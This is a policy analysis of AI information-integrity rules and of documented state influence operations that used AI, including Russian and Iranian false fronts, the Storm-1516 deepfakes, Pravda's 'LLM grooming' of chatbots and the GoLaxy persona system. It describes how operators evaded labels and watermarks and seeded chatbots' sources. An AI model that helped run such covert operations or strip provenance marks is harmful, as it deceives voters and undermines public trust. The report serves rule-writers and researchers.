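# Designing AI rules for information integrity when governments may break them

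## What these rules are and why states are hard to bind

Rules on AI and information integrity are laws, technical standards and codes of practice meant to keep AI-made images, sound, video and text from deceiving the public. China has required labels on all AI-generated content since September 2025, as Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan report in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, and the European Union's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Such rules work best on people who do business under their own names.

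If a New York mattress seller advertises with a video of an AI-made actor, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires the seller to disclose the actor conspicuously, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If a foreign intelligence service puts the same actor into an election video and posts it, unlabelled, from a false account, it will usually pay nothing. The New York statute covers only those who deal in property or services and advertise for a commercial purpose. The EU's AI Act reaches much further, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. But the Act excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's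 copy of the statutory text. Even without that exclusion, a fine requires a named defendant within a court's reach.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | The condition in which people can find accurate information and tell who is speaking to them | A voter can find out whether a candidate really gave the speech in a clip, and who posted it |
| Influence operation | An organised effort to shift opinion or behaviour; covert when it hides who is behind it | A ministry pays a firm to run accounts that pose as local residents |
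| Provenance | A checkable record of a piece of content's origin and later changes | A signed file history names the camera that took a photograph and the program that cropped it |
| Marking | A machine-readable signal that content is AI-made | An image generator puts an invisible watermark in every picture |
| Labelling | A notice, which people can see or hear, that content is AI-made | The words "AI-generated" run along the foot of a video |
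| Disclosure mandate | A legal duty to reveal a fact, such as AI use or a foreign sponsor | New York advertisers must reveal AI-made actors |
| Platform duty | A legal duty on a service that carries other people's content | A social network must keep a label in place when users share the post |
| Verification | Gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement | Inspectors sample a government's videos for the marks it promised to attach |
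| Attribution | A finding, with a stated level of confidence, of who carried out an operation | An agency announces with high confidence that a military unit ran a network of false accounts |

The EU assigns marking and labelling to different parties. Under the AI Act's transparency article, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, the provider (the body that supplies an AI system) must mark its output so that software can detect it. The deployer (the body that uses the system professionally) must tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial, and cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark to do so. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google embeds its SynthID watermark in all the images that its AI generates. Content Credentials, by contrast, are signed provenance records under an open standard called C2PA. They are attached to the file as metadata, so whoever handles the file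 can remove them.

A provenance record covers only the events that somebody recorded. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signed history can be authentic but leave out the one edit that matters. A valid signature also doesn't show whether the picture's caption is true.

Some writers use "influence operation" more narrowly. *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age*, an American essay on Russian and Chinese campaigns, limits the term to a state's campaign aimed at a foreign audience, though it counts truthful stories, scholarships and disaster relief among the methods. This definition excludes a government covertly influencing its own citizens, which rule-writers also have to consider.

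### Four positions a state can hold

A government can write the rule, break it covertly abroad, break it in dealing with its own public, or pressure the companies and certifiers that make the rule work. Many governments do several of these at once.

Governments decide whether the rules they write apply to themselves. The EU did bind public bodies: the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that providers and deployers include public authorities and agencies, so a ministry that publishes a deepfake must label it just as a company must. But each main duty in Article 50 has an exception for systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, and the national security exclusion removes a whole class of activity from the Act. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, an online forum on constitutional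 law, negotiators settled that exclusion in the final stages of the talks, and national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security in practice. Governments elsewhere have gone further in binding themselves. A mandatory standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires federal agencies to put watermarks and metadata on AI-made media, according to BowerGroupAsia's *AI-Generated Content Labeling*. Starling Lab (2026) listed a New York bill, still pending in May, that would require state agencies to attach provenance data where practicable.

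China shows how easily a state can both write rules and break them. Its domestic rule punishes the removal of AI labels. Yet Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, found that party bodies, state agencies and the army were involved in propaganda and disinformation aimed at other countries, and that China-linked actors used AI tools built in China. Governments are drawn to such operations because they are cheap and deniable. The Chinese state generally directs a large network of companies, celebrities and other individuals who spread its messages, which Hanhijärvi notes complicates attribution.

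A government often has no need to hide its conduct from its own public. Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the White House defended an altered image as a meme in January 2026. David Rand, a psychologist at Cornell, told the AP that calling the image a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as a joke. In September, PBS News' *Homeland Security spending $20M in taxpayer funds for pro-Trump ads* (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats had both criticised the department's campaign-style advertisements as a misuse of public money that likely breaks anti-propaganda law. The second case did not depend on AI, but it presents the same obstacle, because the officials who would have to enforce the law usually work for the government that broke it. The meme defence also matters to drafters because Article 50 softens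 the labelling duty for satire, but only for work that is "evidently" satirical, and some disclosure remains due even then.

A government's power to press companies is less visible. Marks depend on the firms that make generators, and signed records depend on certifiers, which issue the digital certificates that cameras and programs use to sign. A record helps viewers only if they can trust the keys and certifiers behind it, so a government that controls a certifier can make its records untrustworthy without touching any content. Hanhijärvi reports that Chinese social media companies already supply data and technology for influence work abroad. Democracies face a version of this problem too. *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age* opposes giving the US government power to block posts, arguing that politically motivated regulators would abuse it. It proposes instead that the government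 publish evidence of foreign origin and ask platforms to act, and that a voluntary body sponsored by the platforms review the requests.

### Why the violator can gain from the rule

Watermarking and labeling AI content can put those who do it at a disadvantage. A provider that watermarks text may lose some fluency or task performance and pay for extra computing and engineering, and its users can switch to a competitor that does not watermark. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) observes that the provider then bears the loss without receiving the full social benefit. Labels can also hurt honest speakers. Across two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that AI labels on political news posts lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Readers may likewise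 be less likely to believe a charity that labels an AI illustration of a real famine.

The covert violator bears none of this, since disclosure would defeat the operation. Penalties hardly deter it either. The deterrent effect of a fine is roughly its size multiplied by the chance that someone identifies the violator and the chance that a court can then collect. Both chances are high for the mattress advertiser, whose name is in the advertisement and whose bank account the court can reach. They are close to zero for a foreign service using false accounts, so even a fine ten times larger would have almost no effect.

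Exemptions written for ordinary users also help a violator hide. The Commission's guidelines exempt individuals from the labelling duty when they make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. A covert operation makes its accounts look like they belong to such individuals. The service running the accounts does not qualify for the exemption, but an outsider who sees only the account cannot know that.

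Labels never cover all AI content. In the sample of platform posts that *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) examined, 58% of the AI-generated or 3D-rendered content carried a platform label or a visible disclosure. If people learn to expect labels on AI content, they may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. That sign becomes less reliable as more of the AI content around them goes unlabelled, and a covert violator adds to the unlabelled share.

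Pawelczyk and colleagues tested how labelling some AI images affects belief in both labelled and unlabelled images. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the six AI images, picked at random. Participants then judged whether each event had really happened, and the researchers rescaled their answers to run from 0 to 1. Labels lowered the score of the images that carried them by about 0.09. Among participants who saw labels, the score for unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

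Whether this helps a violator depends on which unlabelled images gained credibility. Real photographs gained 0.024, which was statistically significant, and AI images gained 0.011, which was not, but the study was too small to show whether the two gains differ. If only real photographs benefit, partial labelling does some good. The two larger experiments also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. So the backfire looks real but small, and its value to a violator is uncertain. Pawelczyk and colleagues still warn against dismissing it, because a slight gain in credibility could add up across a great deal of unlabelled falsehood. Their participants had an average age of 31 and saw posts with blurred account names and no counts of likes, so a campaign with accounts built up over years might do better or worse.

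The rule can also give a state a new way to deny real events. Once people expect authentic footage to carry a signed record, a government can dismiss footage that lacks one. A witness with an old phone may have no such record. *Governing A.I. Across Borders* (Ajunwa and Chang, 2026) describes how Russian officials in 2022 dismissed photographs of a woman injured at the bombed maternity hospital in Mariupol, claiming that an actor had staged the wounds. Legal scholars call the benefit that liars get from general doubt the "liar's dividend".

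### What a rule can still do

Rules can still be useful against states, but designers should expect modest gains, such as making cheating harder. If the convenient generators mark their output, an operator has to strip the mark or use another tool. How hard that is depends on the operator. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) concludes that novices can easily remove visible notices and that sophisticated actors can defeat even the most robust hidden marks. A well-funded intelligence service is a sophisticated actor, but a contractor paid per post may not be.

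A more promising approach is to bind the firms that the violator depends on. Hanhijärvi found that Russia-linked actors mostly use AI tools from the open market because Russia cannot put significant resources into its own. Duties on the companies that sell those tools therefore affect Russian operations, and the EU imposes its marking duty on providers wherever they are based, once they place a system on the Union market. On a natural reading, the national security exclusion does not exempt such a provider, because a product on general sale does not exist exclusively for security purposes, even if a spy agency buys it. China-linked actors can turn to domestic tools, so a rule has to reach them through the platforms that carry their content to foreign audiences. The law on platforms is weaker. The Commission's guidelines say that a platform that merely carries other people's content is not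 a deployer, and only encourage it to preserve marks and labels. Guidance under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, recommends that the largest services label deceptive synthetic media, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains. Ajunwa and Chang warn that where national rules differ, the least restrictive country in effect sets the standard for everyone.

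A news agency or election office that signs its own footage gives people a way to recognise it, whatever a hostile service does. Positive signals like this may also repair part of the damage from missing labels. In earlier work on fact-checking by Pennycook and colleagues, adding a "verified" label to checked stories removed the extra trust that unlabelled stories had been gaining. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite this work and suggest that a "Human-made" label might do the same for images, though their own experiment did not include one.

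Finally, a well-drafted duty makes a breach easier to prove. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that the presence of an AI-made performer triggers New York's duty, whether or not the advertisement is false or misleading. An enforcer therefore does not have to prove falsehood or harm, but it must show that the advertiser actually knew about the performer, which can still be difficult. A breach would be even easier to prove if a government had promised to sign its videos, because anyone could download a video and check for the signature.

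### The order of decisions

A designer starts with the record of what state campaigns have done, because the tools and companies they used determine which duties could affect them. The designer then decides whom to bind, including the government writing the rule, before drafting any duties. These duties cover provenance and marking, hidden sponsors, and platforms and AI companies, and the designer considers how a state would evade each one. The next steps are to work out how to check compliance, which arms control negotiators have struggled with for decades, then how to attribute a violation and how to respond. An agreement between states comes last, because the parties should promise only what they can check and are prepared to answer for.

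If nobody could gather evidence that a party had broken a duty, the designer has to redraft the duty around something outsiders can observe. For example, the designer might replace a pledge never to run covert operations, which outsiders can't verify, with a pledge that every video from a named ministry will carry a valid signature. Outsiders can check the signatures, but the second pledge covers far less.

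## How states have used AI in influence operations

In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had banned two groups of accounts that were helping to run covert influence operations, one from Russia and the other from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* is a threat report, a company's published account of misuse that it found and stopped on its own service. Such reports cover only what one company caught, but they also show what the operators asked the AI to do, which outsiders seldom see. Rule-writers need this information because a duty to mark or label AI content can only work where AI made the material that reached the public, and in the Russian operation AI made rather little of that material.

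### False fronts run from Russia and Iran

OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, a person its operators invented. They ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026), a newsletter analysis of OpenAI's findings, they used the Clark name to hire researchers in the region, pay their salaries and set their tasks. The centre published more than 60 articles. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of this was original research by the hired staff, who apparently had no idea that they worked for Russians. An "AI-generated" label on those articles would have been false, and readers needed to know who was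 paying for them.

According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their activities for unnamed superiors. Fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, made up a minority of the workload. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials responded.

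The operation's biggest success came from tricking schools in Peru. Posing as education officials in Lima, the operators emailed schools and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools complied, according to the operators' own reports, and a Peruvian outlet described one such event. After a Polish outlet covered the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's declared supporters. ChatGPT may have helped draft the emails, but the story reached Poland through news coverage of a real event.

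OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. This was the highest rating OpenAI had given to any operation it had disrupted. Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator, devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution.

| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| One | The operation stays on one platform, in the community where it began |
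| Two | It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading |
| Three | It spreads beyond its own accounts on several platforms |
| Four | Media outside the social platforms pick it up |
| Five | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it |
| Six | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

The scale measures how far an operation's content spreads, not whether people believe it, so one politician's remark can raise an operation to Category Five even if hardly anyone changed their mind. The operators' own reports are even less reliable, since OpenAI found that operators exaggerated their successes and took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

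That habit also weakens the evidence on who was behind the operation. The operators prompted in Russian and appeared to work from Russia, using VPNs to hide their location. OpenAI named no organisation but saw signs of a connection to Politology, a network that grew out of the influence business of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. One sign was that the operators claimed credit for stunts that others had tied to Politology, such as a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. In February 2026 the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners reported, from leaked documents, that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. This would link Dark Clark to the Russian state only if Dark Clark was also connected to Politology, which OpenAI could not confirm.

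AI shaped more of what the public read in the Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, nearly 100 of these articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, mostly small and midsize, and most concerned the conflict between the United States and Iran. NBC News counted at least 21 of them, under four of the false names, in the British outlet Middle East Monitor. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

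The operators of Bogus Bylines also generated batches of comments in English and Persian for social media, which drew few likes, views or replies. One of the outlets that ran their articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook. OpenAI found that the campaigns aimed at established media appeared to reach a wider audience than those built on fake accounts. It could not identify who ran Bogus Bylines, but the activity looked to OpenAI like the work of a commercial firm running influence campaigns for hire. The evidence therefore ties the operation to Iran but only weakly to the Iranian government.

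Two months earlier OpenAI had exposed another false front. The International Burke Institute called itself an expert community based in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles checked on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. The operators, who very likely worked from Russia, used ChatGPT for social media posts promoting the site, not for the articles or the index, and told it to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three. It could not establish how the operators were connected with a few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences.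 According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the site was still publishing after the exposure and still named UNICEF as a partner, although UNICEF had denied it.

### Deepfakes in the 2026 US midterms

AI mattered most in the public content of the campaigns against American candidates. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video of a man who said he was a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, and falsely accused him of sexual misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. The account used the name of a real man, who told Lead Stories that he was not the person speaking (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026).

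The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* puts the audience at more than 850,000 in the first day, after which X suspended the account. NBC News counted more than 1.3 million views on a single post. The fullest account of the method is in a partisan newsletter, *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026). It reports that someone set up the account in September, waited a month, posted the video and had fifteen bots share it at once, and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up. If that is right, the operation needed little more than one convincing video and one real person with a following.

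Shalev reports that Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, tied the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. Separate teams at Clemson and the company Alethea reached the same conclusion. In 2024, Storm-1516 had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that researchers have also linked the group to Russian military intelligence. The Associated Press was more cautious in a story carried as MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), which described videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates.

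The morning after the Talarico video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it and cited sources that did not mention the accusation. At that point, little reliable reporting contradicted the video. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that such a claim carries more authority as a chatbot's answer than as a post. It is not clear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or simply benefited from them.

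A second Russian network, which researchers call "Matryoshka", spread AI videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats. The clips carried the logos of real news outlets. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned of them in early September. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Meduza, the network inflated its view counts, and a clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more, with almost no likes or reposts. View counts are poor evidence of an audience when the operator can buy or fake them. The Talarico figures need the same caution, although at least one large real account seems to have helped in that case.

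Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats on their chambers' intelligence committees, told Politico that a classified US government report had found that Moscow was using AI tools to undermine trust in particular candidates and in the elections. They said the intelligence agencies had found no proven attempt to hack election systems. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*, from September 2026, describes a Russia-aligned operation that used fake accounts and manipulated media against candidates in the United States and Germany.

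### China: small campaigns and a large plan

The Chinese operations that American companies have caught look weak. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that tried to exploit American arguments over data centres and tariffs. The tariff cluster also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* rates the tariff cluster Category One because most of its posts drew little or no visible engagement. The news site CyberScoop reports ratings of One and Two for the two campaigns. It quotes Nimmo describing fake Americans who tried to manipulate a genuine domestic debate, and it notes that OpenAI is not neutral in that debate because it has raised money to build data centres.

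One actor in the June report posed online as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors. The actor also asked ChatGPT for short insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but the model refused to write them. An operator who meets a refusal can turn to another model, and the public record is likely to mislead because work done on a Chinese company's model will not appear in an American company's threat report. Hanhijärvi, who collected data up to September 2025, found that influence networks linked to China and Russia had used AI tools since at least 2022 to strengthen existing tactics, and expected China-linked actors to keep developing their domestic tools.

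In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described in the *New York Times* about 400 pages of leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the documents, GoLaxy had built a system that gathers social media data, profiles individual targets, and generates posts from realistic fake accounts that can adapt as people reply. The company had collected information on at least 117 members of the US Congress. Goldstein and Benson concluded that it had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. They did not show a campaign aimed at the American public, and GoLaxy denied running a bot network or profiling people psychologically. The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what its system achieved.

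If such a system worked as the documents describe, it would differ from every operation that OpenAI caught in 2026 because AI would choose the target, pose as a person and write the message. A watermark in the text would be easy to lose, and platforms would have no single viral post to remove.

### The Pravda network and the chatbots

Storm-1516 may have reached chatbots by accident, but researchers disagree about whether another Russian operation, now usually called Pravda, does so on purpose. In February 2024, VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, exposed Pravda's network of 193 websites, which republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The agency later traced the sites to a web company in Crimea. The network automatically translates its material into dozens of languages. Most of the content is copied, so the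 network does not need generative AI to write anything.

The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are awkward to use and hardly anyone visits them. The group suggested that the articles were instead meant to enter chatbots' training data and search results, so that chatbots would repeat them. It called this "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. NewsGuard then put false claims from the network to ten leading chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated those claims in 33% of their answers. It also cited John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who promotes Russian narratives and had told an audience there that doing so could change AI worldwide.

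*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) doubts that the flood of Pravda articles explains why chatbots cite them. The study asked four chatbots about a range of claims that Russia spreads, and found disinformation in only 5% of answers and a link to a Pravda site in 8%. The links came mainly in answers to narrow questions about which reliable outlets had written little. This suggests that chatbots cite Pravda when they find no better source, and that publishing masses of articles has little effect on subjects that reputable journalists cover.

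The two results are partly compatible. NewsGuard started from falsehoods the Pravda network was known to push, and some of its prompts were leading, so its 33% describes how chatbots handled the network's own claims. The 5% is closer to what an ordinary user might encounter. Neither result shows what the operators intend. Their intention matters less to a designer than it first seems, because a chatbot that handled thinly covered subjects more carefully would weaken the network's effect whatever their aim. Evidence that the articles had shifted a model's answers on well-covered subjects would change this assessment, but the published tests have not found any.

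### Operations by democracies

Governments that write information integrity rules have also run covert campaigns, and the best documented of these did not use generative AI. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (Bing and Schectman, Reuters, 2024) found that the US military ran at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos and disparaged Chinese vaccines, masks and test kits. Their Tagalog slogan was that China is the virus. The campaign began in the spring of 2020 and continued into 2021. The military later extended it to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it told Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatine. The attribution is firmer than almost any other here because a senior US defence official acknowledged the effort to Reuters and Pentagon officials later admitted "missteps" to the Philippine government. Nobody has measured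 how many Filipinos the campaign put off vaccination.

This kind of operation depends little on technology. In this case, contractors wrote the posts, which misled readers about who was speaking. A state could now generate such posts with AI at a fraction of the cost, but a rule against unlabelled AI content would not have covered this campaign.

Another American operation made minor use of AI. In August 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Unheard Voice*, a study of accounts that had promoted pro-Western narratives in Central Asia and the Middle East for almost five years. Some of the accounts used AI-generated faces as profile pictures, as Russian and Chinese operations also commonly did by then. Most posts received only a handful of likes. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, later linked the accounts on its platforms to people associated with the US military.

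Two cases linked to Israel involved much more AI. The older involved Stoic, an Israeli political marketing firm. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) announced that the company had closed the accounts behind several operations, and that its services had not significantly increased their audiences. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, Stoic used the models to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent people and biographies for its fake accounts. OpenAI blamed the firm and did not identify a government client. A week later, the *New York Times* reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and paid about $2 million for it, which the ministry denied.

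The more recent operation aimed at regime change in Iran. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli et al., 2025), a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes a network of more than 50 fake X accounts, which it names PRISONBREAK, that urged Iranians to revolt. The accounts were created in 2023 but hardly used until January 2025. In June, apparently while Israeli aircraft were still attacking Evin Prison in Tehran, the network posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison gate, which several news organisations shared as real. Otherwise the network got little genuine engagement, though some posts reached tens of thousands of views.

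The timing is the strongest evidence in the case, because an outsider would have had difficulty preparing that video before news of the strike came out. Citizen Lab worked through alternative explanations and found the evidence most consistent with the work of an unidentified Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, but did not claim proof.

Reporting since then has revealed ambitions more often than operations. In August 2025, The Intercept published a US special operations document that sought AI tools to influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments", but the document does not show that such tools were used. That autumn, Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine, reported on a $6 million contract under which the US firm Clock Tower X would, among other work for Israel, build websites meant to affect how chatbots such as ChatGPT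 frame their answers. This is close to what critics accuse the Pravda network of doing. The contract became known because US law required the firm to file it as the agent of a foreign government. Anyone who looked up the filing could identify the sponsor, though readers of the websites might not.

### Whether the campaigns change minds

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025, PNAS Nexus) is the closest study of AI's effect on a working state-linked operation. It follows DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to the same circle of operations as Storm-1516. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from other outlets. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a slant, and careless editors left traces of the prompts in some published articles. Those traces let the researchers date the change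 and compare the site before and after it.

After the site began using AI, it published about 2.4 times as many articles a day, on a wider range of subjects. The researchers then showed articles from both periods to 880 American adults, who found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. One weakness of the study is that it compares a single site with its own past. If the site's sponsors also gave it more money in the autumn of 2023, with an American election year approaching, some of the growth would have come without AI. The study also doesn't measure how many people read the site.

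Experiments that show propaganda directly to readers find surprisingly large effects. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) compared real articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns with versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Among 8,221 Americans, 24.4% of those who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original and 43.5% of those who read the GPT-3 version. GPT-3 thus achieved about five-sixths of the effect of the human writers, and it matched them with some human editing.

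Conversations with chatbots may persuade people more than articles do. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had voters talk with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. In the United States, a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of typical political advertisements. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so the measured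 effects are unlikely to be an upper limit.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to read or to talk, whereas a covert campaign has to win people's attention, and most fail. Nimmo told NPR in 2024 that AI helped operators with volume and translation but did not solve their main problem, which was distribution, according to KQED. Evidence since then largely supports this. Almost no one read the Iranian comments or the Chinese posts. The operations that spread relied on others to reach an audience. Dark Clark spread through schools and newspapers, Bogus Bylines through editors, and Storm-1516 through a large real account and then, perhaps without planning it, through chatbots. No state held long, individual conversations with voters in the documented cases, although such conversations had the largest effects in the experiments. The GoLaxy documents describe something close to this.

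Evidence on real exposure is older and suggests weaker effects. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans to their survey answers during the 2016 election. In the sample, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and those users were mostly strong Republicans already. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. A sample of that size could miss a small effect that could matter in a close Senate race. The study also covers only one platform in one election, before generative AI.

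Opinion polls would miss some kinds of harm. The Peruvian schools actually held events, and a member of the European Parliament asked for an entry ban. Someone had to answer the false accusation against Talarico in the last two weeks before the vote. An operation can cause these harms without persuading any voters, so rule-writers have reason to look beyond mass persuasion and protect the institutions through which false claims spread.

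### Where AI entered each operation

The table's last column has gaps partly because of who investigated each operation. Only the company that runs a model can see an operator's private requests, so researchers who began with public posts, as Graphika and the Citizen Lab did, usually cannot see an operation's internal work.

| Case | Did AI make the published content? | Did AI make the persona? | Did AI do back-office work? |
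|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia) | A small part, including fake leaks and audio scripts; human staff produced much of the rest | No AI role reported | Yes, the main use: reports to superiors, translation and editing |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran, client unknown) | AI polished the articles and generated the comments | Operators invented seven journalists; AI's part is unclear | Yes: pitches to editors and internal reports |
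| Burke Institute (very likely Russia) | Promotional posts and replies, but not the website's articles | Logos for some Telegram channels | Yes: summaries of the channels' activity |
| Talarico video (Storm-1516, Russia-linked) | Very likely the whole video | An AI speaker under a real man's name | Unknown |
| Celebrity deepfakes (Matryoshka, Russia-linked) | Yes | AI copies of real celebrities | Unknown |
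| June 2026 clusters (probably China) | Short comments | Operators posed as Americans or immigrants; AI's part is unclear | Yes: gathering information on a dissident |
| GoLaxy (China), according to its own documents | Posts fitted to each target | Yes, lifelike false accounts | Yes: profiles of targets |
| Pravda network (Russia-linked) | Mostly copied and machine-translated | No AI role reported | Unknown |
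| DCWeekly (Russia-linked) | AI rewrote other outlets' articles | No AI role reported | Unknown |
| Philippines vaccine campaign (US military) | No | No | No |
| Pro-Western accounts (linked to the US military) | No AI role reported | AI-generated faces on some accounts | Unknown |
| Stoic (Israeli firm, disputed government client) | Articles and comments | Yes: invented people and biographies | Unknown |
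| PRISONBREAK (probably Israel) | Yes, including the prison video | No AI role established | Unknown |

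## Deciding whom the rule binds, including the government that writes it

Governments, or firms apparently working for them, ran many of the publicly documented influence campaigns. A rule that bound only private companies would miss the government bodies that ordered them. The EU's AI Act binds public bodies by default but exempts certain uses, so its effect on a ministry or an intelligence service depends on how regulators and courts interpret those exemptions.

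### What the EU AI Act covers

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a public authority that builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name is a provider, just like a company that sells one. A deployer is whoever decides what an AI system is for and how to use it, even without technical control over it, so a ministry remains the deployer when a contractor runs the software under its direction. But a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the advertising agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. The same reasoning would let a ministry shift the labelling duty to its advertising agency by never asking how the agency makes its videos. A drafter can close this gap by binding whoever commissions the content as well as whoever generates it.

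According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers whose systems were already on the market when Article 50 took effect in August had until 2 December to start marking their output, but deployers got no extra time for labelling. An AI-made video counts as a deepfake if it resembles a person, place or event that exists or plausibly could, and would look authentic to viewers. A regulator does not have to prove intent to deceive, so a ministry's good intentions are no defence.

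The guidelines go further for conversational AI systems, including bots on social networks. Providers must design these systems to reveal that they are machines. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for someone, must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Few other parts of the AI Act come as close to requiring a covert campaign to reveal its sponsor. If the Act applied, a system like the one in the GoLaxy documents would breach this duty whenever one of its false accounts replied to someone.

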